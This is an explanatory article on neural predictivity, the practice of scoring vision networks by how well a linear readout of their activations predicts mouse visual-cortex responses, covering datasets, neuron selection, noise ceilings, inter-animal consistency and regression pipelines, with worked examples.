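# Linear predictivity of mouse visual cortex as a measure of representational alignment in AI models: what a high score does and does not show

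## What the score measures and where it came from

Neural predictivity measures how closely an artificial neural network's responses to stimuli resemble those of a brain region. Researchers fit a linear map from the network's internal activity to the recorded responses of neurons, then test how well it predicts responses to stimuli left out of the fitting. Neuroscientists developed the method on macaque monkeys, and by 2019 several groups had made such comparisons in mice. Since then, researchers have scored dozens of vision models against mouse recordings, and a 2025 competition used the score to rank AI agents that navigate a virtual world.

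The score is one measure of representational alignment, the similarity between the internal representations of two systems, here a network and a brain area. In AI safety, "alignment" usually means whether an AI system pursues goals that people would endorse. The two are unrelated, so a network whose activity predicted mouse neurons perfectly could be part of a helpful or a harmful system.

### Neurons, areas and recordings

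A neuron signals by firing spikes, which are brief electrical pulses, and in visual cortex its firing rate depends on what the animal is looking at. For this score, a neuron's response to an image is usually a single number, roughly how much the neuron fired in a short window after the image appeared. Experimenters show each image many times and average the counts, because they vary from one showing to the next. With 118 images, each neuron yields a list of 118 averages, and that list is the target of the prediction.

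The primary visual cortex, V1, is the first main stage of visual processing in the cortex. Its neurons respond to simple features such as the orientation of a bar. The higher visual areas lie around it, and Zhuang and colleagues, in *An extended retinotopic map of mouse cortex* (2017), describe four of them as an almost continuous ring. Most of the higher areas are named for directions on the surface of the brain, including LM (lateromedial), AL (anterolateral), RL (rostrolateral), AM (anteromedial) and PM (posteromedial). The mouse has more than ten visual areas, each with its own map of the visual field. Han, Vermaercke and Bonin (2022), in *Diversity of spatiotemporal coding reveals specialized visual processing streams*, measured more than 30,000 neurons across eight of these areas and found that the areas are roughly specialized. AL, RL and AM respond most to coarse patterns that change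 quickly, while PM and two areas further to the side respond most to fine patterns that change slowly.

In the monkey, the areas that support object recognition form a fairly clear chain, from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). The mouse has a flatter arrangement. *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding* (2025) gives the order as V1, RL, LM, AL, PM, AM, but only as a first approximation. Laramée and Boire's review, *Visual cortical areas of the mouse* (2015), points out that the mouse areas are also densely interconnected, mostly in both directions. The mouse therefore has less of a sequence of brain areas to match to successive network layers.

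Much of the mouse work rests on one public collection, the Allen Brain Observatory, which de Vries, Siegle and Koch (2023), in *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory*, describe. It covers V1 and the five higher areas named above. The mice were awake, with their heads held still and their feet on a disc that let them run, and they had no task to perform while gratings, photographs and films passed in front of them. The photographs are 118 natural scenes, each shown 50 times. The Allen Institute recorded more than 63,000 neurons with two-photon calcium imaging, and later more than 40,000 units, in the cortex and deeper regions, with Neuropixels electrodes. (A "unit" is a set of spikes that software has attributed to one neuron.)

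Calcium imaging uses specially bred mice whose neurons make a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, as it does when the cell fires. A microscope scans a flat patch of tissue, typically 1 to 30 times a second. A Neuropixels probe is a thin silicon needle that picks up the spikes themselves. According to *Associations between in vitro, in vivo and in silico cell classes*, it records from 384 contacts along 3.84 millimetres of tissue, 30,000 times a second. Software then assigns the spikes to individual neurons, with some errors.

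The choice of instrument changes the numbers that a network has to predict. In electrode recordings, a burst of four spikes counts the same as four separate spikes, but in imaging the burst can look ten times as large as the separate spikes because more calcium enters the neuron. Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021), in *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons*, compared the two Allen datasets and found that neurons favoured much the same stimuli in both. But a larger share of neurons responded in the electrode data, and the responsive neurons looked more selective in the imaging data. Wei, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology*, also found differences in selectivity between spikes and fluorescence in matched populations. So a score measures how well a network fits a recording,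 which is a somewhat distorted measure of the neurons' activity.

### From activations to a score

An artificial neural network for vision is a stack of layers, each made of many units. In the simplest case, a unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. A layer's activations are the numbers its units produce for a given image. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs some task well. In this literature, the task has most often been sorting the photographs of ImageNet, a collection of over a million images in a thousand categories.

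To score a network, researchers freeze its weights, give it the same images the animal saw, and collect the activations of one layer. For each recorded neuron, they fit a weighted sum of those activations, called the linear readout, to the neuron's responses to some of the images. They then use the fitted readout to predict the neuron's responses to the remaining images and correlate the predictions with the actual responses. The layer's score is the mean or median correlation across all neurons, often corrected for noise in the recordings. Researchers usually repeat this for every layer and report the best score.

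These networks are frozen, unlike digital twins, which researchers train directly on neural recordings to predict responses to new stimuli. Willeke and Fahey (2022) organised SENSORIUM, a digital-twin competition in which entrants trained models on pairs of images and mouse V1 responses. *Mouse vs. AI* (Schneider, Canzano and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition that forbids this. Entrants train an agent only to find a target in a virtual landscape, and the organisers fit a linear readout to mouse neurons afterwards. The score is scientifically interesting because the frozen network, unlike a digital twin, was never trained to predict neurons. If it predicts them well, the resemblance needs some other explanation.

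### From monkeys to mice

Yamins, Hong and colleagues established this approach in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014). They recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two macaques viewed thousands of images. The images showed objects from eight categories at varying positions, sizes and angles against unrelated backgrounds. For each site, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of a network's outputs, which they called a "synthetic neuron", and tested it on new images.

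Yamins and colleagues measured how well thousands of small networks predicted IT. The better a network sorted the objects into categories, the better it predicted IT. The correlation was 0.55 among networks drawn at random and 0.78 among networks that a search had optimised for categorisation. The best networks from that search predicted IT as well as networks selected directly for predicting IT, even though the search had used no neural data. The team then built a larger network whose top layer accounted for 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT (the variance left after allowing for noise), nearly double the figure for the best earlier model. The layer below the top accounted for 51.7% in V4.

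They also tested whether knowing an object's category is enough to predict IT neurons, regardless of how a system works inside. For this control, they scored an imaginary observer with perfect knowledge of the category labels. It predicted IT better than chance but clearly worse than the network did, and it explained almost nothing in V4. So category knowledge alone could not produce the match, and something about the intermediate features mattered.

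In 2018, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues turned the method, which had begun as a way to model IT, into *Brain-Score*, a public ranking that could include any vision network. It combined neural and behavioural tests, and DenseNet-169, CORnet-S and ResNet-101 ranked highest. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2019) describes the neural part. The researchers fitted the readout on nine tenths of 2,560 images and tested it on the remaining tenth. They did this ten times, rotating which tenth was held out, and took the median correlation across neurons.

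The first comparisons with the mouse gave less clear results. Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2019), in *Comparison Against Task Driven Artificial Neural Networks Reveals Functional Organization*, compared the Allen imaging data with VGG16, a deep network trained on ImageNet. They used two measures, neither of which fits a readout for each neuron. The first, a form of representational similarity analysis, measures how similarly a system responds to each pair of images, then correlates the network's values with the cortex's. The second, SVCCA, reduces each system to its 40 strongest directions of variation and finds the combinations of these that correlate best. For each brain area, they identified the VGG16 layer that matched most closely and took its position in the network as a sign of how complex the area's representation was.

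Before using VGG16 as the reference network, they tested whether the method could identify a known layer of it. They sampled units from that layer and treated them as recorded neurons. The method identified the correct layer when given about 1,000 units and roughly as many images as the Allen dataset has. This is an easy version of the test because the simulated neurons came from the reference network itself or, in a further check, from its close relative VGG19.

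All the mouse areas matched the middle layers of VGG16. V1 matched somewhat earlier layers than the rest, and the higher areas showed no clear order among themselves. This fits the flat anatomy, in which the cortex looks more like several parallel branches than a chain. Shi and colleagues cautioned that V1's earlier match might partly reflect the fact that its neurons respond to smaller patches of the scene. AM and RL matched VGG16 poorly, and Shi and colleagues suggested that these areas serve some purpose other than recognising objects. RL's poor match could also come from a problem with the recordings. Nayebi, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, dropped the RL imaging data from their own analysis because the microscope's field of view had straddled the border with the cortex that handles touch.

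In the same year, *How Well Do Deep Neural Networks Trained on Object Recognition* (Cadena, Sinz and colleagues, 2019) used the layers of a network trained on ImageNet to predict the responses of thousands of individual neurons in V1, LM, AL and RL. The network predicted them better than the classical hand-built models did. But the study found no correspondence between the order of the network's layers and the order of the areas, and the same network with random weights predicted the responses just as well.

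In *Neural Regression, Representational Similarity, Model Zoology & Neural Taskonomy at Scale*, Conwell, Mayo and colleagues (2021) described the early mouse results as "far more mixed" than those from primates, and worried that the success in monkeys might be an artefact. Much of the gap came from the choice of network. VGG16 was a primate model, a deep network trained to sort sharp photographs of 224 by 224 pixels into categories chosen by people. Mouse vision is blurry. Even at the upper estimate of a mouse's acuity, about one pixel per degree of the visual field is enough, so an image of 64 by 64 pixels covers most of what V1 receives. When Nayebi and colleagues trained VGG16 on images of that size, with no other change to the design or the task, its noise-corrected score on the Neuropixels data rose from 26.0% to 33.2%.

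Nayebi and colleagues also expressed the scores as a share of inter-animal consistency, which is how well other mice's neurons predict one mouse's neurons. The original VGG16 reached 56% of that level. Their best network, a shallow one trained on small images without category labels, reached 90%. The early work was also limited by having only 118 images for fitting and testing, compared with thousands in the monkey experiments. Nayebi and colleagues expect that more images would help considerably in distinguishing between models.

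In monkeys, networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet predict neurons better. Conwell and colleagues and Nayebi and colleagues both found that this relationship does not hold in mice, even with better networks. Yamins and colleagues had relied on this relationship to argue that optimising for a task pushes a network towards the brain's solution. Their argument needs a different task or a different defence to apply to mice.

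### Three claims that rest on a high score

The most modest claim is that the network's activations contain information that predicts the neurons' responses, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A good score on held-out images supports this almost directly. The form matters because raw pixels also contain all the information in the image, yet no weighted sum of pixels will behave like a neuron that responds to a face wherever it appears.

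A stronger claim is that the network computes as the cortex does. *Brain-Score* assumes that the more closely a network's responses and behavior match the brain's, the more closely its inner workings should match too. The ranking is built on this assumption and does not test it. Two systems can produce linearly related outputs through different steps, just as two programs can sort the same list by different methods.

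The strongest claim is that being brain-like makes a network's internals easier to understand. Kubilius and colleagues come close to this when they propose that matching networks to neuroanatomy might make them "more compact, interpretable" and functionally brain-like. But they expect interpretability because CORnet-S is small and has four parts that stand for four brain areas, not because of its score. When two models have similar scores, they prefer the simpler one. Schneider and colleagues describe a trade-off among models of visual cortex, in which the deep networks that predict neurons best are harder to interpret than the simple models they replaced.

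## Choosing recordings and estimating how much can be predicted

A predictivity score depends on which neurons researchers include and what value they count as a perfect result, both of which they choose before fitting a readout. Depending on the second choice alone, the same correlation can be about 19% or about 63% of that value.

### The Allen recordings

Most mouse studies use the responses to the 118 natural scenes in the two Allen datasets. According to *Survey of spiking in the mouse visual system reveals functional hierarchy* (Siegle, Jia and colleagues, 2021), the Neuropixels mice saw the photographs in greyscale on a screen 15 centimetres from the right eye. Each photograph appeared for a quarter of a second, in random order, with no blank screen before the next. *MouseNet*, a paper on a network whose structure follows mouse anatomy, reports the same timing for calcium imaging.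 Without a gap, activity from one picture can spill into the response to the next. Because the order is random, a given picture usually follows a different one each time, so the spillover mostly averages out over 50 showings.

The two datasets also differ in experimental design. Siegle and colleagues explain that the imaging experiments spread the stimuli over three one-hour sessions with the same neurons, while the electrode experiments used a single three-hour session. The electrode team lowered up to six probes into each mouse, so they could record from all six areas at once, but a typical experiment yielded only about 56 units per area. They also used two sets of stimuli, only one of which included the photographs, so the Neuropixels data for natural scenes come from few animals. After filtering, Nayebi and colleagues had between five and eight mice per area.

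Researchers then have to reduce each recording to one number per image, and their methods differ. For the imaging data, Conwell and colleagues used the output of software that estimates when a neuron was active from the rise and slow fade of its fluorescence, while Nayebi and colleagues averaged the change in brightness itself. For the electrode data, Nayebi and colleagues cut the 250 milliseconds after each image appeared into 10-millisecond bins. Because neurons in different mice become reliable at different times, they averaged, for each mouse and area, over the longest unbroken stretch in which the typical unit responded consistently from one set of showings to another. Two groups can therefore start from the same public dataset and end up predicting somewhat different numbers.

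### Which neurons to keep

Many neurons in mouse visual cortex give no consistent response to photographs. In the Allen imaging survey, the largest class of neurons did not respond reliably to any of the stimuli, and this class grew larger in higher visual areas. No model can predict a response that does not repeat, so researchers usually remove these neurons first.

Conwell and colleagues started with about 59,610 imaged neurons and kept 6,619, or one in nine. They applied three filters:

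- They kept only excitatory neurons, which make the cells they connect to more likely to fire. This removed the inhibitory neurons, which make other cells less likely to fire.
- They dropped neurons whose peak responses to the photographs changed significantly with the mouse's running speed.
- They split the 50 showings of each image into two sets of 25, averaged each set, and kept only neurons whose two lists of averages correlated at 0.8 or more.

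The number of surviving neurons varies widely between areas. Conwell and colleagues' *Appendix for Neural Regression, Representational Similarity, Model Zoology & Neural Taskonomy* lists 3,150 in V1 and 2,051 in LM, but only 189 in AM and 64 in RL. (The listed counts add up to slightly more than 6,619.) Because the overall ranking averages over areas, the 64 neurons in RL carry as much weight as the 3,150 in V1. RL is also the area whose imaging data Nayebi and colleagues left out.

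A lower threshold keeps many more neurons. Nayebi and colleagues required a reliability of only 0.3 and kept 16,228 imaged neurons in five areas, even though they too removed neurons affected by running, as well as mice with few usable neurons. Their Neuropixels set, which they trusted more, had 1,731 units in six areas.

Neither threshold is obviously right. A strict one gives cleaner data, but from a smaller and less typical part of the cortex. It also does not guarantee the highest scores. Conwell and colleagues plotted their results against the threshold and concluded that 0.7 or 0.75 might have worked better than 0.8. A good score on their selection is evidence about the most repeatable ninth of the recorded neurons. It does not show how well the same network would predict the rest, including neurons that respond to pictures but also depend heavily on what the animal is doing.

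### Activity that does not come from the image

The running filter addresses movement-related neural activity, which is a much larger problem in mice than in monkeys. *Facemap*, a paper on modelling neural activity from video of the animal's face, reports that running, whisking and sniffing drive neurons across the mouse brain. Different neurons respond to different combinations of movements, even while the mouse watches stimuli or makes decisions. *Pan-cortical 2-photon mesoscopic imaging and neurobehavioral alignment in awake, behaving mice* summarises similar evidence that rapid changes in arousal and movement account for a significant share of activity across the cortex.

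*Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements* applied the approach of the mouse studies to macaques and, unlike those studies, found that body and face movements explained very little of the trial-to-trial variation in the early visual areas. Movements appeared to matter more when the researchers did not control what fell on the monkey's retina. The image on the retina shifts when the eyes move, so some of an apparent movement signal can be a visual signal.

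The size of the effect in mice depends on what the mice are doing. For mice in a quiet, wakeful state, *Visual information is broadcast among cortical areas in discrete channels* reports that the stimulus explained about 30% of the variance in single-trial responses and pupil measures of arousal explained about 3.5%. In *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding*, a model that combined the stimulus, the animal's behaviour and its internal brain state explained only 27% of single neurons' variability.

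A vision network has access to only one of the three. As a simplification, suppose that

response = f(image) + b(state of the animal) + random variation

A frozen network produces the same activations every time it receives the same image, so the readout makes the same prediction for all 50 showings. At best that prediction equals f. The network receives no information about b, which changes when the mouse starts running or becomes drowsy.

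Averaging over 50 showings reduces this problem, because the mouse will usually run during some showings of every picture and rest during others. Averaging does not help if the picture itself causes the movement. If one photograph regularly startled the mice, the movement signal would appear in every set of showings and look like a visual response. Filtering on running speed would remove only some of these cases, because a mouse can also whisk or shift its posture while standing still.

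### Passive viewing and tasks

The mice that saw the 118 photographs had no task to perform. In a separate experiment, Siegle and colleagues recorded from 12 mice that did. One photograph flashed repeatedly, and after a random number of flashes a different one replaced it. The mouse earned a reward if it licked a spout in response to the change. After an hour, the team withdrew the spout and replayed the same images in the same order, which let them compare responses with and without the task.

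Neurons responded more strongly to a new photograph than to a repeated one. This difference grew from the thalamus, which relays signals from the eye, up to AM, the highest area the team recorded. It was also larger during the task than during the replay, so neurons getting used to a repeated picture cannot fully explain it. The team then trained a classifier to detect changes from the neurons' activity. Its output matched the mouse's hits and misses better in the higher areas, and not at all in the thalamus.

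A network that processes one image at a time would predict the same response in all of these conditions. A network with some memory of earlier images could in principle predict the stronger response to a change, but it still could not predict the difference between a mouse that is working and one that is only watching. Passive recordings leave out this difference, which probably makes the neurons easier to predict from images alone. But they also leave out some of what visual cortex does when the animal is using it, which matters for comparisons with agents that learn to act, like those in the Mouse vs. AI competition.

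### Reliability and noise correction

Split-half reliability estimates how well a neuron's average responses would repeat in a second, identical experiment. Researchers randomly divide the showings of each image into two halves, average each half, and correlate the two lists of averages across images. Call this correlation r. Let V be the variance of the neuron's true responses across images, and N the variance from one showing of an image to the next. With 25 showings in each half,

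r = V / (V + N/25)

An average over all 50 showings is more reliable than an average over 25. The Spearman–Brown correction estimates the reliability of the full average, R, from the correlation between the halves:

R = 2r / (1 + r)

Substituting the first formula into the second gives V / (V + N/50), the same expression with twice as many showings. A neuron whose halves correlate at r = 0.8 has R = 0.89.

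The signal looks very clean mostly because the responses have been averaged. When r is 0.8, N is 6.25 times as large as V, so the image accounts for only about 14% of the variance in the neuron's single responses. For a neuron that just passes Nayebi and colleagues' threshold, with R = 0.3, it accounts for less than 1%.

Noise in the averages also limits the score. Suppose a network predicted a neuron's true responses perfectly. Its predictions would still correlate with the recorded averages at less than 1, because the averages contain noise. The highest correlation it could reach is the square root of R. (It is the square root because only one of the two lists is noisy here, whereas both are noisy when researchers compare two halves of the data.) If R is 0.9, this noise ceiling is about 0.95. The simplest noise correction divides the raw correlation, c, by the ceiling:

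corrected score = c / √R

The correction raises a raw correlation of 0.30 to 0.32 for a neuron with R = 0.9, and to 0.55 for a neuron with R = 0.3. A corrected score of 1 would mean that the network predicts all of the repeatable part of the neuron's response to images.

Nayebi and colleagues use a longer version, because noise also affects the fitting of the readout. They fit the readout to averages from one half of the showings, predict the responses to held-out images, and compare these predictions with averages from the other half:

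corrected score = Corr(p₁, s₂) / √(Rp × Rs)

Here p₁ stands for the predictions of the readout fitted to the first half of the showings, and s₂ for the neuron's average responses in the second half. Rs is the neuron's reliability on the held-out images. Rp measures how closely the predictions of readouts fitted to each half agree. Both Rs and Rp include the Spearman–Brown correction.

The derivation assumes that the correlation between predictions and recordings equals the correlation between predictions and true responses multiplied by the correlation between true responses and recordings. Nayebi and colleagues consider this reasonable when there are many images, but the held-out set here has 59. The formula also corrects slightly too little, because Rs describes an average over all the showings while s₂ is an average over half of them. For a neuron with r = 0.8, this makes the corrected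 score at least 5% too low, and the error is larger for noisier neurons.

### Other mice as the target

Split-half reliability is a demanding standard because it compares a neuron with itself. Even a perfect model of mouse vision would need a readout for each neuron, and researchers would have to fit that readout to a few dozen images. Noise correction doesn't correct for the difficulty of fitting to so few images.

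Inter-animal consistency is a standard based on how well the neurons of other mice predict the responses of one mouse. Researchers hold out one mouse, pool the neurons recorded in the same area of all the others, and treat the pool as if it were a layer of a network. They fit the same kind of regression they use for a network and test it on held-out images. Nayebi and colleagues pool the other animals because a single mouse often has too few neurons for a good estimate. Conwell and colleagues do much the same and call the result the "intermouse score".

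There are two reasons to prefer this target. First, Nayebi and colleagues want a model to explain the responses that are common across animals. A general model of mouse visual cortex need not reproduce a response that occurs in only one mouse because of a quirk in its wiring. Second, predictions from other mice's neurons use the same regression and the same few images, so they give an idea of how well a good source of predictions can do under those conditions.

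A network could exceed this value, although people often call it a ceiling. Conwell and colleagues gave the regression 4,096 noise-free features from each network layer. For a neuron in RL, the other mice provided fewer than 64 selected neurons, each with some noise. A network that predicted the neuron better than the other mice did would not have to be more similar to the mouse's cortex than they are, because it might only have supplied more and cleaner features.

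### The same correlation on two scales

Conwell and colleagues reported how far their networks fell short of both targets, split-half reliability and the intermouse score. They took the best layer of each network for each area and averaged over networks and areas. The average shortfall was 0.728 from split-half reliability, which ranged from 0.886 to 0.906 across areas, but only 0.0985 from the intermouse score. (The paper prints the first distance as "728", without the decimal point.)

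Subtracting 0.728 from roughly 0.90 gives a raw correlation of about 0.17 for the networks. Adding 0.0985 to that gives about 0.27 for the other mice. The best network trained on ImageNet scored 0.209 in the appendix, somewhat above average. The percentages below are approximate because they come from rounded averages.

| Target | Approximate value | Average network (0.17) | Best ImageNet network (0.209) |
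| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split-half reliability | 0.90 | 19% | 23% |
| Noise ceiling (√0.90) | 0.95 | 18% | 22% |
| Other mice | 0.27 | 63% | 77% |

The same predictions from an average network therefore reach about a fifth of the first target and almost two thirds of the third. Conwell and colleagues conclude both that the networks are far from the noise ceiling and that some of them predict a mouse's neurons almost as well as other mice do.

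These are shares of a correlation, and shares of variance are much smaller. Squaring 0.17 and dividing by the reliability of 0.90 gives about 3% of the explainable variance, and the same calculation for the other mice gives about 8%. Both figures are a little low, because squaring an average correlation gives less than averaging the squares. Even so, with this regression and this many images, the neurons of other mice seem to leave around nine tenths of the explainable variance unpredicted. This is more likely because the data are too limited than because mice have so little in common.

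### Why the target from other mice is so low

Nayebi and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. First, they modelled how inter-animal consistency depends on the number of neurons by fitting the curve a·log₁₀(n) + b, where n is the size of the sample relative to the existing dataset and a and b are constants, and extending it to larger populations. In the extrapolation, consistency rose towards 1 in both datasets, and faster in the Neuropixels data. The curve is a poor guide to exactly how many neurons would be enough, because it eventually exceeds 1, the maximum possible correlation. But it suggests that consistency had not levelled off at the number of neurons available.

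The researchers then examined the effect of the number of images. Neural responses from the other mice predicted responses to the images used for fitting much better than responses to held-out images, as happens when a regression has too few examples to learn from. As the researchers added images, consistency on the held-out ones rose steadily and had not levelled off at 118. They therefore expect more images to help in comparing models, perhaps more than extra neurons, which have received most of the experimental effort.

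This affects how to read the 90% of inter-animal consistency that their best network reached. The network's noise-corrected score on the Neuropixels data was 41.3%, a correlation of 0.413. If that is 90% of the target, the target is about 0.46. The figures for the original VGG16 imply the same value. A network that predicted the whole explainable response would have a corrected score of 1, so the best network's 0.413 corresponds to about 17% of the explainable variance. The target of 0.46 is also not comparable with the 0.27 from Conwell and colleagues, who used different recordings, a different regression and no noise correction.

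With more neurons and images, the target would probably rise, and so would the network's score, because its readout also had only 59 images to learn from. If the target rose to 0.80 and the network stayed at 0.413, the network would drop from 90% of the target to 52%. Nobody can tell from 118 photographs which would rise faster, so the remaining 10% is not a reliable estimate of how much the network still gets wrong.

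## Fitting the linear readout and testing it on held-out data

After choosing the neurons, researchers save the activations of every layer of the model. One layer can produce millions of numbers per image, so they usually reduce these to a few thousand features or fewer. They then fit a readout for each neuron, correlate its predictions with the neuron's responses to held-out images, average the correlations over neurons and choose a layer.

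A 2026 Stanford lecture teaches much the same steps for BBScore, a framework for scoring more than 60 pretrained models. The Mouse vs. AI competition also fits a linear readout to frozen activations. But BBScore alone offers 21 ways to measure the match, and researchers who use a linear readout still make different choices at almost every step.

### Ridge regression by hand

Ordinary regression picks the weights that give the smallest squared errors on the training images. Ridge regression adds a cost for large weights, so it minimises

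Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

Here yᵢ is the neuron's response to training image i, ŷᵢ is the prediction, wⱼ is the weight on feature j, and λ is the penalty. With a single feature x, and with the averages subtracted from both x and y, the solution is

w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ)

Suppose a neuron's average responses to four training images are 2, 4, 6 and 12 spikes, and the feature's activations for those images are 1, 2, 4 and 5. The average response is 6 and the average activation is 3. Subtracting them leaves −4, −2, 0 and 6 for the neuron and −2, −1, 1 and 2 for the feature. The products add up to 22 and the squared activations to 10, so a penalty of 1 gives

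w = 22 / (10 + 1) = 2

Without the penalty, the weight would be 2.2. The readout predicts a response by subtracting 3 from the activation, multiplying the result by 2 and adding 6.

| Image | Activation | Prediction | Recorded response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Training 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Training 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Training 4 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| Test 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Test 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
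| Test 3 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Test 4 | 6 | 12 | 9 |

Only the test images count towards the score. Their predictions differ from their own average by −6, −2, 2 and 6, and the recorded responses differ from theirs by −3, 1, −1 and 3. The correlation is therefore

r = (18 − 2 − 2 + 18) / √(80 × 20) = 32 / 40 = 0.8

All four predictions are wrong by 3 spikes, despite the high correlation of 0.8. Always guessing the training average, 6, would have done better, with squared errors adding up to 20 instead of 36. Correlation misses this because it measures only whether the predictions rise and fall with the responses, not whether they are the right size. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) instead uses out-of-sample R², which is 1 minus the readout's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the training average. Here it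 is 1 − 36/20 = −0.8.

The penalty made no difference to the correlation in this example, because changing the only weight from 2.2 to 2 just rescales the predictions. With many features, it changes how much each one contributes. The general solution is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X has one row per training image and one column per feature, and I is the identity matrix. XᵀX plays the role of Σx², and Xᵀy the role of Σxy.

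The ridge penalty shrinks the weights along some directions of the activations more than others. Along each principal component, ridge regression multiplies the unpenalised weight by s / (s + λ), where λ is the penalty and s is the sum of the squared activations along that component. For example, if s = 10 and λ = 1, the factor is 10/11. Components along which the activations barely vary have a small s, so their weights shrink the most. The factor also depends on the scale of the activations. Making all the activations ten times larger has the same effect on the predictions as making λ a hundred times smaller. A penalty of 1 can therefore shrink the weights heavily for one network and barely at all for another, unless researchers first put the activations on a common scale.

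### More features than images

With 4,096 features and 118 images, a linear readout fitted without a penalty can match every training response exactly. Each image supplies one equation and each weight is an unknown, so there are 118 equations in 4,096 unknowns. These equations have a solution for any list of responses, including random numbers, unless the activations for one image are a linear combination of those for the others.

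There are infinitely many solutions, and they make different predictions for new images. In an example with two training images and three features, image A has activations 1, 0 and 1, and the neuron's response to it is 5. Image B has activations 0, 1 and 1, and the response is 2. The weights (5, 2, 0), (4, 1, 1) and (3, 0, 2) all fit both images exactly. For a new image with activations 1, 1 and 0, they predict 7, 5 and 3 respectively.

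All three readouts fit the training images perfectly, so those images can't show which readout will best predict responses to new ones. Ridge regression penalises large weights. The squared weights of the three readouts add up to 29, 18 and 13, so ridge regression would rank the last one best. Readouts with small weights often predict responses to new images well, but this is not guaranteed.

A penalty of 1 may not prevent a near-perfect fit. If each of the 4,096 features had a variance of 1 across the images, s would average about 4,100, and ridge regression would keep more than 99.9% of the weight along a typical component. A training correlation close to 1 is therefore no evidence about the network, so the score has to come from images left out of the fit.

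### Principal-component regression and partial least squares

Researchers can also limit the fit by using fewer features. In principal-component regression, they find the direction in which the activations vary most across images, then the direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. They run an ordinary regression on the first k directions and drop the rest, whereas ridge regression shrinks the weaker directions gradually instead of dropping them. Because researchers choose these directions without using the neuron's responses, they can drop one that varies little but predicts those responses well.

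Partial least squares (PLS) uses the neuron's responses to build its components. In the first component, each feature is weighted in proportion to its covariance with the neuron's responses to the training images. PLS then removes that component from the features and repeats the calculation on what is left. After 25 rounds, the readout is a weighted sum of the 25 components.

Covariance depends on how much a feature varies as well as how strongly it correlates with the neuron's response. A feature with a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.3 gets more than three times the weight of a feature with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. So all three methods favour directions with large variance, which is one reason some networks' activations suit regression better than others'.

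### Three pipelines compared

| | *Brain-Score* | Conwell and colleagues | Nayebi and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal | Macaque | Mouse | Mouse |
| Reduction and regression | 1,000 principal components, then PLS with 25 components | 4,096 sparse random projections, then ridge with a penalty of 1 | PLS with 25 components |
| Images per fit | 2,304 of 2,560 | 117 of 118 | 59 of 118 |
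| Held-out images | A tenth at a time | One at a time | A random half, ten times |
| Summary over neurons | Median | Mean | Median, after noise correction |

*Brain-Score* found ordinary regression slow and not robust enough with so many features, so it first reduces a network's activations to 1,000 principal components, computed from the network's activations for a separate set of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The components are therefore the same in every split, and the test images don't influence them. However, this step discards any information outside those 1,000 directions before the regression is fitted to the neuron's responses.

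Conwell and colleagues replaced the principal components with sparse random projections, each of which adds up a small random selection of activations with random signs. This keeps the distances between images roughly intact, and the number of projections needed depends on the number of images, not the size of the layer. For 118 images and an error of up to 10% in the squared distances, the usual formula gives about 4,090 projections. Unlike principal components, random projections don't favour the directions in which the activations vary most, though the ridge penalty applied afterwards still does.

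Memory use and computing time drove much of this choice. According to the *Appendix for Neural Regression, Representational Similarity, Model Zoology & Neural Taskonomy*, finding the principal components of a single layer of a large network such as VGG16 could take 450 gigabytes of memory. In a speed test, ridge regression took 0.29 seconds, compared with 1.31 seconds for PLS with 10 components, and the average R² differed by only 0.004.

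Nayebi and colleagues instead compared several regressions by inter-animal consistency. PLS did best, slightly ahead of ridge, and it also made their results comparable with earlier work on monkeys. Choosing the method on mice alone is sensible because no network's score can influence the choice. But they took the number of components from the monkey studies, which had far more images. *Brain-Score* has about 92 training images for each of its 25 components, while Nayebi and colleagues have just over two. In Conwell and colleagues' tests on mouse data, 10 components did about as well as 20 or 30.

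Scores from different pipelines are not comparable, even for the same neurons, because the choice of pipeline can affect a score more than the choice of network. When Conwell and colleagues ran their method on *Brain-Score*'s monkey recordings, the score of AlexNet, an early and fairly small image classifier, rose from 0.550 to 0.641 in area V4 and from 0.508 to 0.593 in IT. With the pipeline fixed, the V4 scores of 20 networks ranged only from 0.641 to 0.675. Changing the regression raised AlexNet's V4 score by almost three times the gap between the best and worst of the 20. The comparison is provisional because official *Brain-Score* results also use images that are not public.

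The score also depends on whether it is the mean or the median over neurons. A few very predictable neurons can raise the mean but hardly affect the median. *Brain-Score* uses the median because the scores of single neurons are usually far from normally distributed.

### Holding out one image at a time

All three pipelines use cross-validation, which means repeating the fit with different images held out. With so few photographs, it is tempting to hold out only one at a time, so that each fit can use the other 117. Refitting every readout 118 times would be slow, but ridge regression has a shortcut. The error for an image left out of the fit is

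e / (1 − h)

where e is the error when the image is included, and h is how much its own prediction moves when its recorded response changes by one unit. In the worked example, the readout predicts 10 for the fourth training image and the neuron gave 12, so e is 2. Here h is 0.61, and the formula gives 5.2. Refitting by hand on the other three images gives a prediction of 6.8, which is indeed 5.2 too low. Generalised cross-validation, which Conwell and colleagues use, is a version of this shortcut.

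*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) identifies a problem with this approach. Leaving out an image with a high response lowers the average of the remaining responses, and leaving out one with a low response raises it. In the example, the other three responses average 4 when the response of 12 is left out, and 7.3 when the response of 2 is left out. A readout whose features carry no information will predict roughly the training average, so its predictions go down as the true responses go up, and it scores close to −1 instead of the 0 it should score.

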